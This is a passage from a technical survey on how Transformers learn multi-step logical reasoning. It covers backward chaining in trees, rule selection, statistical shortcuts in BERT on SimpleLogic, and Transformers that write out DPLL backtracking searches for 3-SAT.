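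In theory, writing out intermediate steps should help, and Saparov and colleagues tried two formats. In the first, the model received the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far and had to name the next one. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. In the second format, the model alternated between choosing a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour and naming such a neighbour. It did well at choosing the vertex, but on large graphs it did poorly at naming the neighbour, which only requires finding the right edge in the input and checking that its endpoint is new.

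*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that ordinary training leads a one-layer Transformer to find paths in trees when the model writes out its steps, and that the learned rule also works on trees that weren't in the training data. This result is more favourable than that of Saparov and colleagues, but the two are compatible because a walk from the goal to the root of a tree never has to choose between edges, whereas the graphs Saparov and colleagues used have vertices with several parents and several children.

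### Backward chaining in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used this property of trees and found a slower search method. They generated random binary trees with 16 nodes and trained a six-layer decoder to write the path from the root to a given leaf. The input was a shuffled list of edges followed by the leaf and the root. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote 99.7 percent of paths correctly on 15,000 new trees. It had to find the first step of each path before writing anything, so the main part of the search happened in a single pass.

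The model uses *backward chaining*, which starts from the goal and works back one rule at a time. The first layer copies the start of each edge onto the token for its end, and copies the goal onto the last token of the input. In the second layer, attention at the last token finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies the node where that edge starts. Each later layer repeats this step from the node just copied. Each layer after the first therefore climbs one edge, so six layers can climb five.

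Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information if the proposed account is right. In their account, the output of attention in layer 3 encodes only which node is two edges above the goal. It should therefore be interchangeable between two trees with the same node there, however much they differ elsewhere. They swapped such outputs in every layer and recovered almost all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. This is unusually strong evidence because the account predicts in advance which swaps should be harmless.

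For longer paths, the model also runs backward chaining from other nodes. It stores the results at *register tokens*, Brinkmann and colleagues' term for tokens with no further use, such as commas. On the chain of eight edges above, the last token would hold 9, 8, 7 and 6 after four layers. If a register token had started at 6, it would hold 6, 5, 4 and 3. The two lists overlap at 6, so merging them extends the path to 3 in one step. A probe could read these partial paths from the register tokens with a score of 0.93 out of 1. Replacing the register activations with those from another tree had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it substantially changed predictions for longer ones.

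The register tokens don't account for all of the model's behavior, because the last two layers also apply a heuristic. These layers lower the scores of leaves, which raises the relative scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. If the goal is several steps away, the next node can't be a leaf, so the heuristic rules out some wrong moves without finding the path. The model, which is 99.7 percent accurate, therefore combines a correct algorithm for short paths with an informed guess for some long ones.

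The models of Saparov and colleagues may have relied more on merging because they were not decoders, so every token could attend to the whole list of edges. In a decoder, a token near the beginning of the list can't build a complete set, so the order of the list can matter. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer Transformer followed chains of three rules perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1 percent on chains of four and 25.1 percent on chains of five. According to the paper's theory, three layers can handle four rules only if the third rule appears after both the second and the fourth, because its token can then collect both neighbours. If the rules come in random order, this happens a third of the time. The 46.1 percent accuracy would fit a model that solves all of those cases and gets about a fifth of the others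 right. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled edges but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, so their account is less certain for other orders.

### Choosing a rule with two premises

*A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) studies a task that, unlike path-finding, includes a rule with two premises. A typical problem has the rules "K implies D", "V implies E", "D or E implies A", "P implies T" and "T implies S", and the facts that K is true, V is false and P is true. When asked about A, the model has to write a short proof: K is true, so D is true, so A is true. In other problems, the two-premise rule uses "and", or the question is about the separate chain from P to S.

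The first word of the proof is the hardest because, before writing "K", the model has to determine which chain the question concerns, where that chain begins and which of its starting facts matters. Hong and colleagues trained small decoders without MLPs on two million such problems. The smallest that reached 100 percent accuracy had three layers with three attention heads each.

This model computes its first word differently depending on which chain the question concerns. The second layer's output at the queried variable has a component along a particular direction that is positive for the plain chain and negative for the chain with "and" or "or". If the component is positive, the third layer puts over 90 percent of its attention on the queried variable, where a probe can already read the start of the plain chain with 97 percent accuracy. If it is negative, the third layer attends to the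 rules and facts instead.

To test the switch, Hong and colleagues subtracted the direction in 500 problems about the plain chain, and the model consistently wrote the correct first word for the two-premise chain. Adding the direction in problems about the two-premise chain moved over 95 percent of the third layer's attention to the queried variable, but in more than 90 percent of cases the model did not write the correct start of the plain chain, likely because that answer wasn't available to copy. Linear probes for the start of the plain chain reached at most 32.7 percent accuracy when the question was about the two-premise chain.

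For the two-premise chain, the first two layers produce a partial answer. With "or" they pass on true variables, since one true premise proves an "or". With "and" they pass on false variables, since one false premise blocks an "and". In the example, they would pass on K and P. The third layer also identifies the chain's two starting variables, K and V, and only K is in both lists.

To check that the third layer uses the partial answer, Hong and colleagues replaced that answer with the one from the same problem with "and" and "or" exchanged. Accuracy fell from 100 to 71 percent. Even a complete switch would have lowered it only to about 50 percent, because with random truth values the two starting facts have the same value in half of all problems, and either variable is then an acceptable first word.

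Hong and colleagues also examined three language models that nobody had trained specifically on this task: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. These received a shorter version with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", after a few worked examples. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, tested only on problems with "or", were right about 70 and 83 percent of the time. Gemma-2-27B got 86 percent on the full version. (An appendix calls its accuracy nearly perfect.)

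They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that respond to the question. In a problem with a question about C, they replaced one attention head's output with its output when the question is about E. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted from the first word of the proof for C to the first word of the proof for E. In Gemma-2-9B, only a few heads had much effect, and they fall into four groups, roughly in order of depth. The first group finds the queried rule, the second moves information about it to the position where the answer begins, the third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the variable to write.

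In a second test, Hong and colleagues checked whether these 13 heads are enough by running the original problem with all other heads fixed to their outputs from the altered problem. The table gives the model's preference for the correct first word as a fraction of its normal strength. A negative number means the model preferred the answer to the altered problem.

| Heads responding to the original question | Preference for the correct word |
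|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except those that find the rule | −0.97 |
| All except those that move its information | −0.40 |
| All except those that process facts | 0.17 |
| All except those that select the answer | −1.11 |

Together, the 13 heads restore nearly all of the preference, and each group is needed. The test didn't fix the MLPs' outputs, because MLPs don't move information between positions. Another intervention supports the role of the first group, the heads that find the rule. Hong and colleagues swapped the positions of the two rules in the input, which doesn't change the answer, and copied only the keys at the rule positions from the swapped version. This had the largest effect on the output when done in the heads that find the rule.

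Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have the same four groups, although the analysis of Gemma-2-27B is less complete. Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of through the last group. All three language models do most of the computation only after they reach the question, whereas the three-layer model mixes the steps together.

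These results concern one short template, and the pretrained models had to apply only one rule. The heads show how a language model selects a rule and a fact from its input, but not how it would join several rules, whether by merging sets, backward chaining or another method.

### SimpleLogic and statistical shortcuts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, had earlier tested rules with several premises on a much larger scale. (This is a different group from Zhang, Chen and Chen, who built the matched pairs.) In the 2022 paper's problem set, SimpleLogic, a model reads some facts and rules in simple English and must decide whether another fact follows. Each problem has 5 to 30 possible facts, at most four times as many rules, and one to three premises per rule. The proofs need up to six rounds of forward chaining.

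"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" uses the 12-layer version of BERT, a pretrained encoder. The paper first sets the model's weights by hand so that one layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The hand-set model solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds, so the architecture has enough capacity for them.

They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. The "rules first" generator draws facts and rules at random and computes which conclusions follow. The "labels first" generator randomly labels conclusions true or false, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of rounds needed. The last test set is a variant of "labels first" with more alternative proofs.

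| Training data | Test data | 0 rounds | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
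| Both | More alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 80.3 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining works the same way regardless of which generator produced the problem, so none of these models can have learned to do it for all six rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT learned *statistical features*, properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. The simplest is the number of rules. In the "rules first" data, the conclusion follows well over half the time when a problem has more than 40 rules.

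This correlation is hard to avoid because adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes old ones unprovable. Under almost any generator, problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable conclusions. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the data in which, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules carried almost no information about whether a conclusion was provable. But other features still correlate with the label, such as how many branches the rules create. Removing all these correlations together would require balanced labels for every combination of the features' values, which Zhang and colleagues consider infeasible.

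The accuracies show that the models fail more clearly than they show why. The model trained on "labels first" data gets only two thirds of the one-round problems from the other generator right, which suggests that it relied on statistics. But the model trained on "rules first" data fails more gradually and still gets 96 percent right at three rounds. It might carry out a few rounds correctly and fall back on statistics for the rest, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model guesses on long paths.

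Saparov and colleagues later confirmed that the training data can determine whether a model learns to search. Their model trained on random graphs scored 99 percent on its own distribution but 26 percent at a lookahead of five, the same pattern as in SimpleLogic. Their balanced model passed the kind of test that BERT failed, scoring 99 percent on random graphs and 100 percent on stars, although its training examples came from neither generator. Learning from examples therefore doesn't inevitably produce shortcuts, at least for path finding on small graphs.

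The two experiments used different amounts of training data as well as different generators. Saparov and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of new examples, while Zhang and colleagues created 560,000 per generator, so some of BERT's failure may come from too little data. The balanced generator also produces only rules with one premise. Hong and colleagues' three-layer model handles a rule with two premises, but its test problems came from the same template as its training problems, and BERT also looked almost perfect when its test problems were generated the same way as its training problems.

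## Transformers that write out a backtracking search for 3-SAT

In the SimpleLogic experiments, BERT had to answer in a single pass. A decoder that writes out its steps can chain as many deductions as it has room for. It can also guess and later withdraw the guess, which 3-SAT requires but rule chaining does not. Pan and colleagues proved that a Transformer can solve 3-SAT this way, compiled the construction into a working network, and trained ordinary Transformers on written searches. We know which algorithm the compiled network runs because Pan and colleagues wrote it, but our only evidence about the trained networks' algorithm is the steps they write.

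### A search on six clauses

Pan and colleagues illustrate the search with a formula of four variables:

| Number | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄ |
| 2 | not x₁ or x₃ or x₄ |
| 3 | not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ |
| 4 | x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄ |
| 5 | x₁ or x₂ or not x₄ |
| 6 | x₁ or not x₂ or x₄ |

The model reads this formula and then writes a DPLL search, one token at a time. Most tokens are literals. A special token before a literal marks it as a guess, and a literal without one is a deduction. Another special token marks a backtrack.

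| Attempt | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | guess x₂, guess x₁, deduce not x₄ (clause 1), deduce x₃ (clause 2) | clause 3 is false |
| 2 | repeat the guess x₂, reverse the other guess to not x₁, deduce not x₄ (clause 4) | clause 6 is false |
| 3 | reverse the guess x₂ to not x₂, guess x₃, guess x₄, deduce x₁ (clause 5) | every clause is true |

In the second attempt, not x₁ no longer counts as a guess, because the first attempt showed that x₁ cannot be true if x₂ is. The only guess left to reverse is therefore x₂. If a conflict occurs when no guesses are left, the model answers "unsatisfiable". (The trace in the paper's appendix ends with x₁ false, but this must be a slip, since it would make clause 5 false.)

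The two conflicts come from an unlucky first guess. The literal not x₂ appears in four of the six clauses, and once x₂ is false, the remaining clauses can't produce a conflict whatever the model guesses next. The compiled network's rule for guessing favours literals that are common in the clauses still to be satisfied.

### One dot product per clause

At every step, the model must check whether the current partial assignment satisfies the formula, contradicts it or forces another literal. Pan and colleagues reduce all three checks to counting literals. They write each clause as a vector of zeros and ones with one entry for every possible literal, so four variables need eight entries. They write the assignment as two such vectors, one with a 1 for every true literal and another with a 1 for every literal that isn't false.

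Here is clause 3 at the point in the first attempt where x₁ and x₂ are true and the other variables are open:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | not x₁ | not x₂ | not x₃ | not x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True literals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literals that aren't false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The first two rows have a dot product of 0, so the clause has no true literal yet. The first and third rows have a dot product of 1, so exactly one literal can still make the clause true. That literal is ¬x₃, so x₃ must be false.

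The same clause shows the other possible outcomes at different points in the search:

| Current assignment | True literals in clause 3 | Literals that aren't false | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ true | 0 | 2 | none yet |
| x₁ and x₂ true | 0 | 1 | x₃ must be false |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ true, x₄ false | 0 | 0 | conflict |
| x₂ false | 1 | 3 | the clause is true |

An assignment satisfies the formula if the first count is at least 1 for every clause, and it contradicts the formula if the second count is 0 for any clause. A second count of 1 gives a deduction unless the clause's one remaining literal is already true, as in clause 1 after the model has written not x₄. The network therefore has to discard literals whose variables already have values.

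### Letting attention find the clause that matters

Attention scores are dot products too, so a Transformer can compute these counts for all clauses at once. In the construction, the query at the latest position of the trace is the assignment vector, and the key at the end of each clause is the clause vector multiplied by −1, so the clause with the smallest count gets the highest score. A dummy position at the start of the sequence has a fixed score that acts as a threshold.

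For the satisfaction test, the dummy scores −0.5. If every clause has at least one true literal, they all score −1 or lower, so the dummy has the highest score and passes on a 1, meaning "satisfied". If some clause has no true literal, it scores 0, which is higher than the dummy's score, and passes on a 0. The conflict test works the same way, but uses literals that aren't false in place of true literals.

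For deductions, the dummy scores −1.5, so clauses with exactly one remaining literal score higher, at −1. In the example, when x₁ and x₂ are true, these are clauses 1 and 3. The average of their vectors has ½ in the entries for not x₃ and not x₄. The attention head multiplies this average by the number of clauses, here six, which raises both entries to 3. The MLP then caps every entry at 1 and removes the variables that already have values. The remaining entries are all the literals that unit propagation can deduce at that moment, here not x₃ and not x₄, and the model writes one of them.

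This assumes attention that gives all its weight to the best-scoring positions, which softmax only approximates. Pan and colleagues improve the approximation by multiplying the scores by a constant, β. Suppose a formula has 88 clauses, each with exactly one true literal, so each scores half a point below the dummy. With β = 20, each clause gets about 1/22,000 of the dummy's weight, and together they hardly matter. With β = 5, the clauses would together get about seven times the dummy's weight, and the test would fail. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that the compiled network made no errors on matched pairs when β was 17.5 or more, and that below 17.5 its accuracy fell as the number of variables grew.

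### From the tests to the next token

The first four layers of the construction prepare the vectors. At the end of each clause, attention averages the literals since the previous clause ended, and the MLP multiplies the average by the number of literals to get their sum. The same operation turns the literals written since the last backtrack into the assignment vector. The fifth layer runs the three tests, and the last two layers combine the results with other conditions, such as whether the current attempt contains a guess.

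The output layer then chooses the next token in a fixed order of priority. It writes "satisfiable" if every clause is true. If there is a conflict, it writes "unsatisfiable" when there is no guess to reverse and the backtrack token when there is one. Otherwise, it writes a deduction if one is available and a new guess if not.

Backtracking takes more work because a decoder can't erase what it has written. After a backtrack token, the model copies the previous attempt up to the last guess, then writes the opposite of that guess. To copy the token at position m, it has to attend to exactly that position, so it gives each position j the score −(m − j)², which is 0 at m and −1 or lower everywhere else. This score expands to −m² + 2mj − j², which is the dot product of the query (m², m, 1) and the key (−1, 2j, −j²), so ordinary attention can compute it.

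### The theorem and its dependence on size

The theorem holds for any maximum number of variables p and clauses c. For each choice of p and c, a decoder with 7 layers and 5 attention heads per layer decides whether any 3-SAT formula within those limits is satisfiable, writing at most p·2^(p+1) tokens before it answers. Its vector length grows in proportion to p, and its parameter count in proportion to p².

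The bound of p·2^(p+1) tokens covers the worst case, in which the model deduces nothing and has to try all 2^p assignments. Each attempt takes up to 2p tokens, because each of the p variables needs a guess marker and a literal. With only T backtracks, the trace has at most (2p + 1)(T + 1) tokens. For the example, which has four variables and two backtracks, this limit is 27 tokens, compared with 128 under the general bound. The actual trace has 19.

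The number of clauses doesn't appear in either bound, because the network checks all of them in each pass. This is the main advantage over the earlier constructions that simulate a Turing machine, which write at least one token per machine step. A one-tape Turing machine has to move through the formula symbol by symbol, so it would need many steps for a single deduction.

The theorem gives a separate network for each maximum formula size. The network for 20 variables has no token for x₂₁ and no entries for it in its vectors. Handling more clauses would also require sharper attention and a larger multiplier in the attention head that finds deductions. In the version published at ICML in 2025, Pan and colleagues call this a "non-uniform model of computation", the standard term for a family of machines with one member for each input size.

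This result is weaker than one about a single network for all sizes, because a different network for each size can have information about that size built in. There are only finitely many formulas with at most p variables and c clauses, so a large enough table of answers could decide them all. The theorem is much stronger than the existence of such a table, since its networks are small and have a fixed depth. The networks also don't store answers, because one short program generates every network from p and c. Still, each network only accepts formulas up to a fixed size, while a conventional DPLL solver is a single program that accepts formulas of any size.

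### PARAT and the compiled network

Pan and colleagues argue only at a high level that all the operations fit together in seven layers, so a working implementation is a useful check. They built PARAT, a compiler that turns a program written in the style of NumPy, a Python library for arrays, into the weights of a Transformer. The program can contain arithmetic, indexing and calls to a library of functions, but no loops or branches that depend on the data. PARAT works out how the operations depend on each other, converts each operation into attention, an MLP or a linear map, and assigns it to a layer and to its own part of the vectors.

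An earlier compiler, Tracr, proved impractical for this because it represents a token's position with a separate entry for every possible position, and combining two positions requires a lookup table whose size grows with the cube of the sequence length. PARAT instead stores the position as a single number.

The compiled network handles formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. Pan and colleagues tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, one for each number of variables from 4 to 20 and each of three ways of generating formulas. The network answered all 102,000 correctly. The formulas had between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which they are hardest to solve, and a third of the sets consisted of matched pairs that differ in one literal.

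Traces were also far shorter than the theorem's worst-case bound. On formulas with p variables, none exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables, where the theorem's bound is about 42 million. Deduction evidently rules out most assignments before the model has to try them. These results come from small random formulas, though, so we shouldn't extrapolate them to hundreds of variables or to formulas designed to be difficult.

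### Transformers trained on written searches

The trained models use the architecture of the Llama language models and have 70 million or 160 million parameters, though an appendix gives the larger size as 140 million. Each training set contains 500,000 formulas, together with searches that a conventional solver wrote in the format above. Pan and colleagues made one training set for each combination of three distributions and two size ranges, 6 to 10 variables and 11 to 15. The *marginal* distribution consists of matched pairs, the *random* distribution consists of independently drawn clauses, and the *skewed* distribution favours some variables and one of the two signs.

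The models learned to predict every token of the search but not the tokens of the formula. Memorizing formulas would not have helped much, because there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible formulas with only six variables.

Every model was more than 99 percent accurate on new formulas with numbers of variables in the training range, including on the two distributions it hadn't trained on. The model trained and tested on matched pairs with 6 to 10 variables was 99.88 percent accurate. Surface statistics can't explain this result, since the model made errors on at most 0.24 percent of the pairs.

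Pan and colleagues also checked whether every step in the model's traces was valid. A valid trace can differ from the solver's in its guesses and in the order of its deductions. The table gives the percentage of traces with no invalid steps.

| Variables | Training set | Tested on marginal | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | Marginal | 98.50 | 99.40 | 99.38 |
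| 6 to 10 | Random | 97.33 | 99.04 | 99.16 |
| 6 to 10 | Skewed | 88.72 | 93.12 | 97.72 |
| 11 to 15 | Marginal | 98.66 | 98.56 | 97.02 |
| 11 to 15 | Random | 97.57 | 97.99 | 95.98 |
| 11 to 15 | Skewed | 86.06 | 91.70 | 91.51 |

The models trained on skewed formulas made the most mistakes, particularly on matched pairs. With 11 to 15 variables, only 86.06 percent of these traces were fully valid, yet 99.81 percent of the answers were right, so the model must have reached the right answer through an invalid search on nearly 14 percent of the formulas.

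Some errors are harmless. If the formula is unsatisfiable, an unjustified deduction only removes assignments that would have failed anyway. If the formula is satisfiable, the deduction acts like an unmarked guess, and the search can still succeed as long as a solution remains. Measuring only answer accuracy would have missed these errors, so checking whole traces is more informative.

These results look much better than BERT's on SimpleLogic, where BERT failed when the test problems came from a different generator than the training problems. Pan and colleagues credit the written steps. But written steps both give the model more computation and show it during training what to compute. BERT had neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

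Pan and colleagues tested models from both size ranges on formulas with 4 to 20 variables. Performance fell sharply once the formulas had more variables than those in training, and neither group learned a search that kept working on larger formulas. The training formulas used variable names from the whole range up to x₂₀, so unfamiliar variable names did not cause the drop.

### What a valid trace leaves open

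A trace without errors is strong evidence that the model's behaviour follows DPLL, but it doesn't show how the model computes each step. When a model correctly writes "not x₄" in the example, it has found a clause with one remaining literal, and it could have done so in several ways.

The Transformer might compare the current assignment with all clauses at once, as in the construction. Or it might check only the clauses that contain the negation of the literal it has just written, since that step can't make a literal false in any other clause. With the second method, it would also need to keep track of earlier deductions it hasn't written yet. Both methods can produce the same trace.

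The model might also find a solution internally before it writes out the search. A formula with 6 to 10 variables has between 64 and 1,024 assignments, few enough that a network with thousands of neurons could in principle test many of them at once, as the two-layer 2-SAT model did with 32. A model that did this would seldom guess wrongly on satisfiable formulas, so a simple first check would be to compare its number of backtracks on them with that of the solver it imitates.

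The trained networks can't be exact copies of the construction, because the smaller one has six layers instead of seven and both represent positions differently. Pan and colleagues tested only the models' written output, which doesn't show whether they use a similar method internally. An experimenter could test this by replacing the activations at the end of one clause with those from a different clause. If later layers read clauses from these positions, the model's next deduction should change as if the formula had changed. The traces also don't show whether a model backtracks because it has checked the current assignment or because of the preceding steps. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) addresses this question.

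### Whether larger formulas need a larger network

The theorem by Pan and colleagues shows that a network of a certain size is enough, and that size depends on the number of variables. They suggest that the failure on larger formulas therefore corroborates the theorem, but this doesn't follow, because the theorem puts no lower limit on the size of other networks that could solve the problem.

The compiled network has one fixed set of weights and, in tests, solves formulas with 4 to 20 variables. Its construction needs 40 vector entries to represent the literals of 20 variables, plus some working space, and the trained models have vectors of 512 or 768 entries. So the theorem doesn't explain why a model trained on 10 variables should fail on 15.

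Older constructions, in which Transformers simulate Turing machines, show that a fixed network can handle formulas with more than 20 variables. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) surveys these constructions. Pérez and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder, and Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the idea to a decoder alone. A Turing machine can run DPLL on formulas of any size if it writes each variable's number using several digits, so these Transformers can too, given enough written steps and numerical precision.

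*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for Transformers that should in principle generalize to longer inputs. It uses a small programming language whose programs correspond to softmax Transformers of this kind, and shows that the language can express any computation, given written steps and a suitable encoding of relative positions. So in theory, a Transformer could carry out a complete SAT search and also generalize to larger formulas. The proof doesn't establish whether training on DPLL traces would find such a network, or how long its traces would be.

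The explanation for the failure must therefore lie in training. Longer traces probably don't add enough opportunities for error to account for it. The bound on the length of the compiled model's traces grows about fivefold between 8 and 20 variables. If a model writes 98.5 percent of its traces without error, and its error rate per token stays the same, it should still get about 93 percent right when the traces are five times as long. A much larger drop than this means that the individual steps become less reliable.

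One likely reason is that larger formulas put tokens at positions unfamiliar to the model. Before the search begins, a formula with 10 variables takes up at most 176 tokens, while one with 20 takes up at least 328. The model also had room for only 850 tokens in total, and Pan and colleagues counted an unfinished search as a wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could run out of space and be marked wrong without making a logical mistake.

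### Training to guess better

Training on a solver's searches also teaches a model to reproduce the solver's bad guesses. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, started with the same kind of imitation and then tried to improve the guesses. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 8 layers and 42 million parameters on transcripts of searches that apply simple rules for as long as possible, then guess, and backtrack after a dead end.

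Giannoulis and colleagues changed the training signal to reward every valid next step, because several are often equally good. In the six-clause example, not x₃ and not x₄ both follow once x₁ and x₂ are true. Ordinary training rewards only the literal that the solver happened to write first and penalizes the other.

One test problem was *1-in-3 SAT*, in which every clause has three literals and exactly one of them must be true. The model found a solution 99 percent of the time. The problem is NP-complete, like 3-SAT, but its clauses allow more deductions. If one literal in a clause is true, the other two must be false, whereas in 3-SAT they can be either true or false. The score also doesn't measure how well the model would recognize that a formula has no solution.

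Most of the work concerns Sudoku, where the model also reached 99 percent accuracy on randomly generated 9×9 puzzles. Giannoulis and colleagues found that about 99.8 percent of these puzzles need at most one guess, because the simple rules complete the rest once the right digit is in the right cell. Success on them is therefore good evidence that the model applies the rules reliably, but weaker evidence that it can carry out a search with many nested guesses.

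This observation led Giannoulis and colleagues to a second training method, which allows only one guess per attempt and starts over after each failure. If the model picks a helpful guess with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average, or fifty when q = 0.02. They designed a training loss that measures the length of the solution directly, and it worked better than the standard loss. The method also outperformed the full search with nested guesses. They attribute this to the training data, which now contained only successful guesses, so the model no longer learned to imitate wrong ones.

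### Imitating a solver that learns clauses

Modern solvers go further than DPLL by learning a new clause from each conflict. In the first attempt on the six clauses, clause 3 became false because x₁, x₂ and x₃ were all true. Clause 2 had forced x₃ to be true because x₁ was true and x₄ was false, and clause 1 had forced x₄ to be false because x₁ and x₂ were true. Tracing the conflict back shows that setting x₁ and x₂ to true was enough to cause it. The solver can therefore add the clause (not x₁ or not x₂), which prevents it from setting both variables to true again, whatever the values of the others.

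In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026) report preliminary experiments on imitating such a solver. They split its work into three procedures: the main loop that guesses and backtracks, unit propagation, and conflict analysis. A Transformer with 9.5 million parameters learned from 400,000 traces of each, taken from formulas with 5 to 15 variables. When the model writes a command to read the assignment or the clauses, an external program inserts them into the text, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the state of the search.

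The table shows how often the model trained on all three procedures reproduced a trace exactly, in percent.

| Procedure | 5 to 15 variables | 16 to 25 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6 | 87.7 |
| Unit propagation | 96.9 | 65.0 |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3 | 47.1 |

Each trace covers one call to one procedure, and solving a formula takes many calls. On formulas of the training size, the solver averages 11.5 calls to unit propagation, 4.1 to conflict analysis and 8.2 to the main loop. If errors were independent, the model would reproduce every trace for a formula exactly only about half the time. This could overstate or understate how often it solves the formula, because the comparison is between strings of tokens and counts a valid deduction in a different order as an error. Hyner and colleagues don't report how often the model reaches the right answer.

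The external program always supplied the correct state, so losing track of the assignment can't fully explain why learned solver steps do worse on larger problems. Length may again play a part, since traces for the larger formulas averaged 3,858 tokens, close to the model's limit of 4,096, compared with 2,333 for the smaller ones. The drop was largest for conflict analysis, perhaps because it has to follow a chain of reasons back through several clauses, while unit propagation can examine each clause separately.

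## Deciding when to backtrack from the current state or from past steps

Whether a search should backtrack depends only on its current state. In the six-clause formula from the previous section, one search might guess x₂ and then x₁, while another guesses x₁ and then x₂. Both end up with the same two variables set to true, so unit propagation reaches a conflict and both have to backtrack. But a Transformer that learns from a solver's written record receives the earlier guesses as well as the current assignment, and it can use either to predict the solver's next step.

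In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether Transformers use the current state or past steps to decide when to backtrack. They found that ordinary training produces models that depend heavily on past steps, and they proposed a change to attention that prevents this.

### What the model decides

The models that Pan and colleagues trained wrote out whole DPLL traces, deductions included. Phua and colleagues give the model a smaller job and leave the rest to conventional code:

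| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choose a variable and guess its value | model |
| Apply unit propagation | external code |
| Find clauses that have become false | external code |
| Write the current state into the text | external code |
| Decide whether to continue or backtrack | model |
| Return to the right earlier guess | external code |

Each search step becomes a *decision block* of text that contains the current state and the action taken. The model's input is the formula followed by all previous decision blocks, so it grows with each step.

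Once propagation has exposed any conflict, the correct rule is simple: backtrack if a clause is false or a variable has no possible value left, and continue otherwise. Phua and colleagues call this *reactive* detection of dead ends. *Anticipatory* detection, which they call "proactive", means recognizing a dead end before any conflict appears.

The six-clause formula has such a dead end right after x₂ is guessed true. Every clause that isn't yet true still has at least two open literals, so unit propagation can't deduce anything. But no solution has x₂ true, because both values of x₁ then lead to a conflict, as the first two attempts in the previous section showed. Detecting this dead end requires checking both values of x₁, whereas reactive detection only requires recognizing a conflict that the external code has already found.

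### Scattered retrieval

Even a simple decision is hard to learn if the information it needs is spread over the whole record. Phua and colleagues show this with a task that involves no logic, in which a Transformer reads a tree and writes the order in which depth-first search visits its nodes. The search may leave a node only after visiting all its children. The plain format records each visit where it happened, so the model has to collect the visited children from many places in the text. Phua and colleagues call the resulting failure *scattered retrieval*.

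If the model has to retrieve k items and gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability r^k. Here are some examples, with values of r chosen for illustration:

| Items to retrieve (k) | All correct if r = 0.99 | All correct if r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 93.8% |
| 128 | 27.6% | 88.0% |

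To test the formula, Phua and colleagues trained models on trees with a single root and between 4 and 128 children. They estimated r from the trees with four children, and r^k predicted the accuracy on larger trees well, except for those with 128 children.

However, r improves with training, so it is not a fixed limit of the architecture. With 64 children, models trained on the plain format eventually reached at least 99.9 percent, although they needed about 20 passes through the data to reach 99 percent. The formula also can't explain the results with 128 children. Under the formula, doubling k should square the accuracy, but models with 32 extra memory tokens were right 100 percent of the time with 64 children and 1.6 percent of the time with 128. Phua and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of training, not to retrieval.

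Their remedy, *localization*, repeats the relevant information in the current block. For trees, this means listing the children already visited. Models then reached 99 percent in fewer than ten passes, but with 64 children the text grew from 455 tokens to 7,402. For 3-SAT, each block lists the unassigned variables and whether propagation has forced each one to be true, forced it to be false or left it open.

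### History entanglement

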